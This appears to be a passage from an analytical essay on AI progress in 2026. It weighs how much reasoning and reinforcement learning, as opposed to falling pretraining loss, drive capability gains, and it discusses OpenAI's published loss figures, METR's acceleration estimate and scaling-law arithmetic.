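The model had the same number of dimensions throughout, so more room for features can't explain either gain. But it could write intermediate results as text and use them as input, so an answer no longer depended on a single pass through the layers. Taking the most common answer across attempts removes mistakes that vary between them. The base model's score probably understates what it had learned, because pretraining does not teach a model to answer competition problems in the required form.

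Models with similar pretraining losses can have quite different capability scores. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, still considers the loss an excellent tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026).

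The effect is visible across the industry. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, and Epoch AI found that the best score on it began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. In a related analysis, it found that progress accelerated on three of four measures of capability. The exception was based on WeirdML, a programming test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on those conditions.

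Timing alone can't prove the cause, because inference compute and reinforcement learning increased together. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that a pseudonymous blogger began in 2024, reports that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. That difference would make sense if each acceleration came when the company adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. But others attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI systems that help with research, and the scores can't show which explanation is right.

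In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured how much models improved when pretraining loss was held constant. Among open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download, scores at a fixed loss rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. The result was about the same whether Ivanov measured the loss on code, web text or other pretraining data. So roughly half of the recent improvement in these models came without a lower pretraining loss. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure also applies to the leading closed models.

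### The faster fall in pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and proposed that developers use this loss as a shared measure of progress. The figures are log-perplexities (cross-entropy losses) on a fixed set of code from OpenAI's codebase. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68.

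In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models, plotted by release date. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Cotra and Denain work at METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR estimates the ratio could be anywhere from 4 to 10, depending on how one fits the trend.

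The earlier trend was very uneven. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), it then changed little until GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3. So the ratio of seven compares the recent pace with an average that covers both one large drop and a long plateau.

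The measurement also has weaknesses. OpenAI acknowledges that the test set of code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether OpenAI adjusted the figures for this. If a new tokenizer cut the same code into 5% fewer tokens, an equally good model would have a loss per token of 0.96 instead of 0.91, a change equal to about two years of the earlier trend. Training on more code would lower this loss without necessarily improving the prediction of other text.

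An acceleration over time does not by itself contradict a theory with fixed exponents, because a scaling law relates loss to model size and data, not to the date. Suppose the reducible loss falls as 1/C^(1/6), where C is effective compute: the compute actually used, multiplied by the savings from better methods. If C grows by a factor of e^g each year, the loss falls each year at a rate of

(g/6) × (L − E)

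With steady growth in compute, the fall slows as the loss approaches its floor, E. A sevenfold acceleration therefore requires g to rise at least sevenfold, unless the exponent changed. What that means in practice depends on the floor, which nobody outside OpenAI can estimate well. Taking the loss in February 2026 as 0.9, the formula gives:

| Assumed floor | Yearly growth in effective compute before February 2026 | Yearly growth after | Growth needed to get from 0.91 to 0.76 |
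|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2-fold | 2.8-fold | 2.9-fold |
| 0.3 | 1.2-fold | 4.8-fold | 5.4-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.4-fold | 10-fold | 15-fold |
| 0.6 | 1.6-fold | 23-fold | 53-fold |

The slow period looks more unusual than the fast one. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year. Ho and colleagues' halving time of 8 months multiplies that by about 2.8, for total growth of 11- to 14-fold a year. With a floor of 0.5, the pace since February 2026 is close to that long-run trend, and the earlier pace is far below it. The recent pace would be exceptional if the floor were 0.6 or higher.

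gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives a history that fits this reading. OpenAI had failed for about two years to scale up its pretraining. When it solved the problem around March 2026, two years of accumulated research and unused computing capacity took effect at almost the same time. gw considers this the explanation that others have to beat. Anthropic's record gives it some support. As Techkoll reports, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different test data, so their losses can't be compared directly.

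Task scores began rising faster in 2024, when OpenAI's loss was barely changing. When the loss began to fall quickly in 2026, neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index showed a corresponding change in trend. In a research note that Techkoll describes, METR researchers propose that models also differ in how well they use a large number of output tokens. Progress in that ability could have raised scores during the plateau, and slower progress in it could have hidden the effect of better pretraining afterwards. Testing this hypothesis would require scores for the same models with and without long reasoning.

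We can't tell from the published losses which part of a scaling law changed. A larger model, more data and a better recipe would all lower the curve, and OpenAI has not published the sizes of its models or datasets. To find out, the company would have to train one series of small and medium models with its 2023 recipe and another with its 2026 recipe, then subtract the floor from each series' losses. If the results formed parallel lines on logarithmic axes, the new recipe would have changed only the coefficients, which Liu and Gore's theory allows. A steeper line for the 2026 recipe would mean that the exponents had changed, and the theory would have to explain why.
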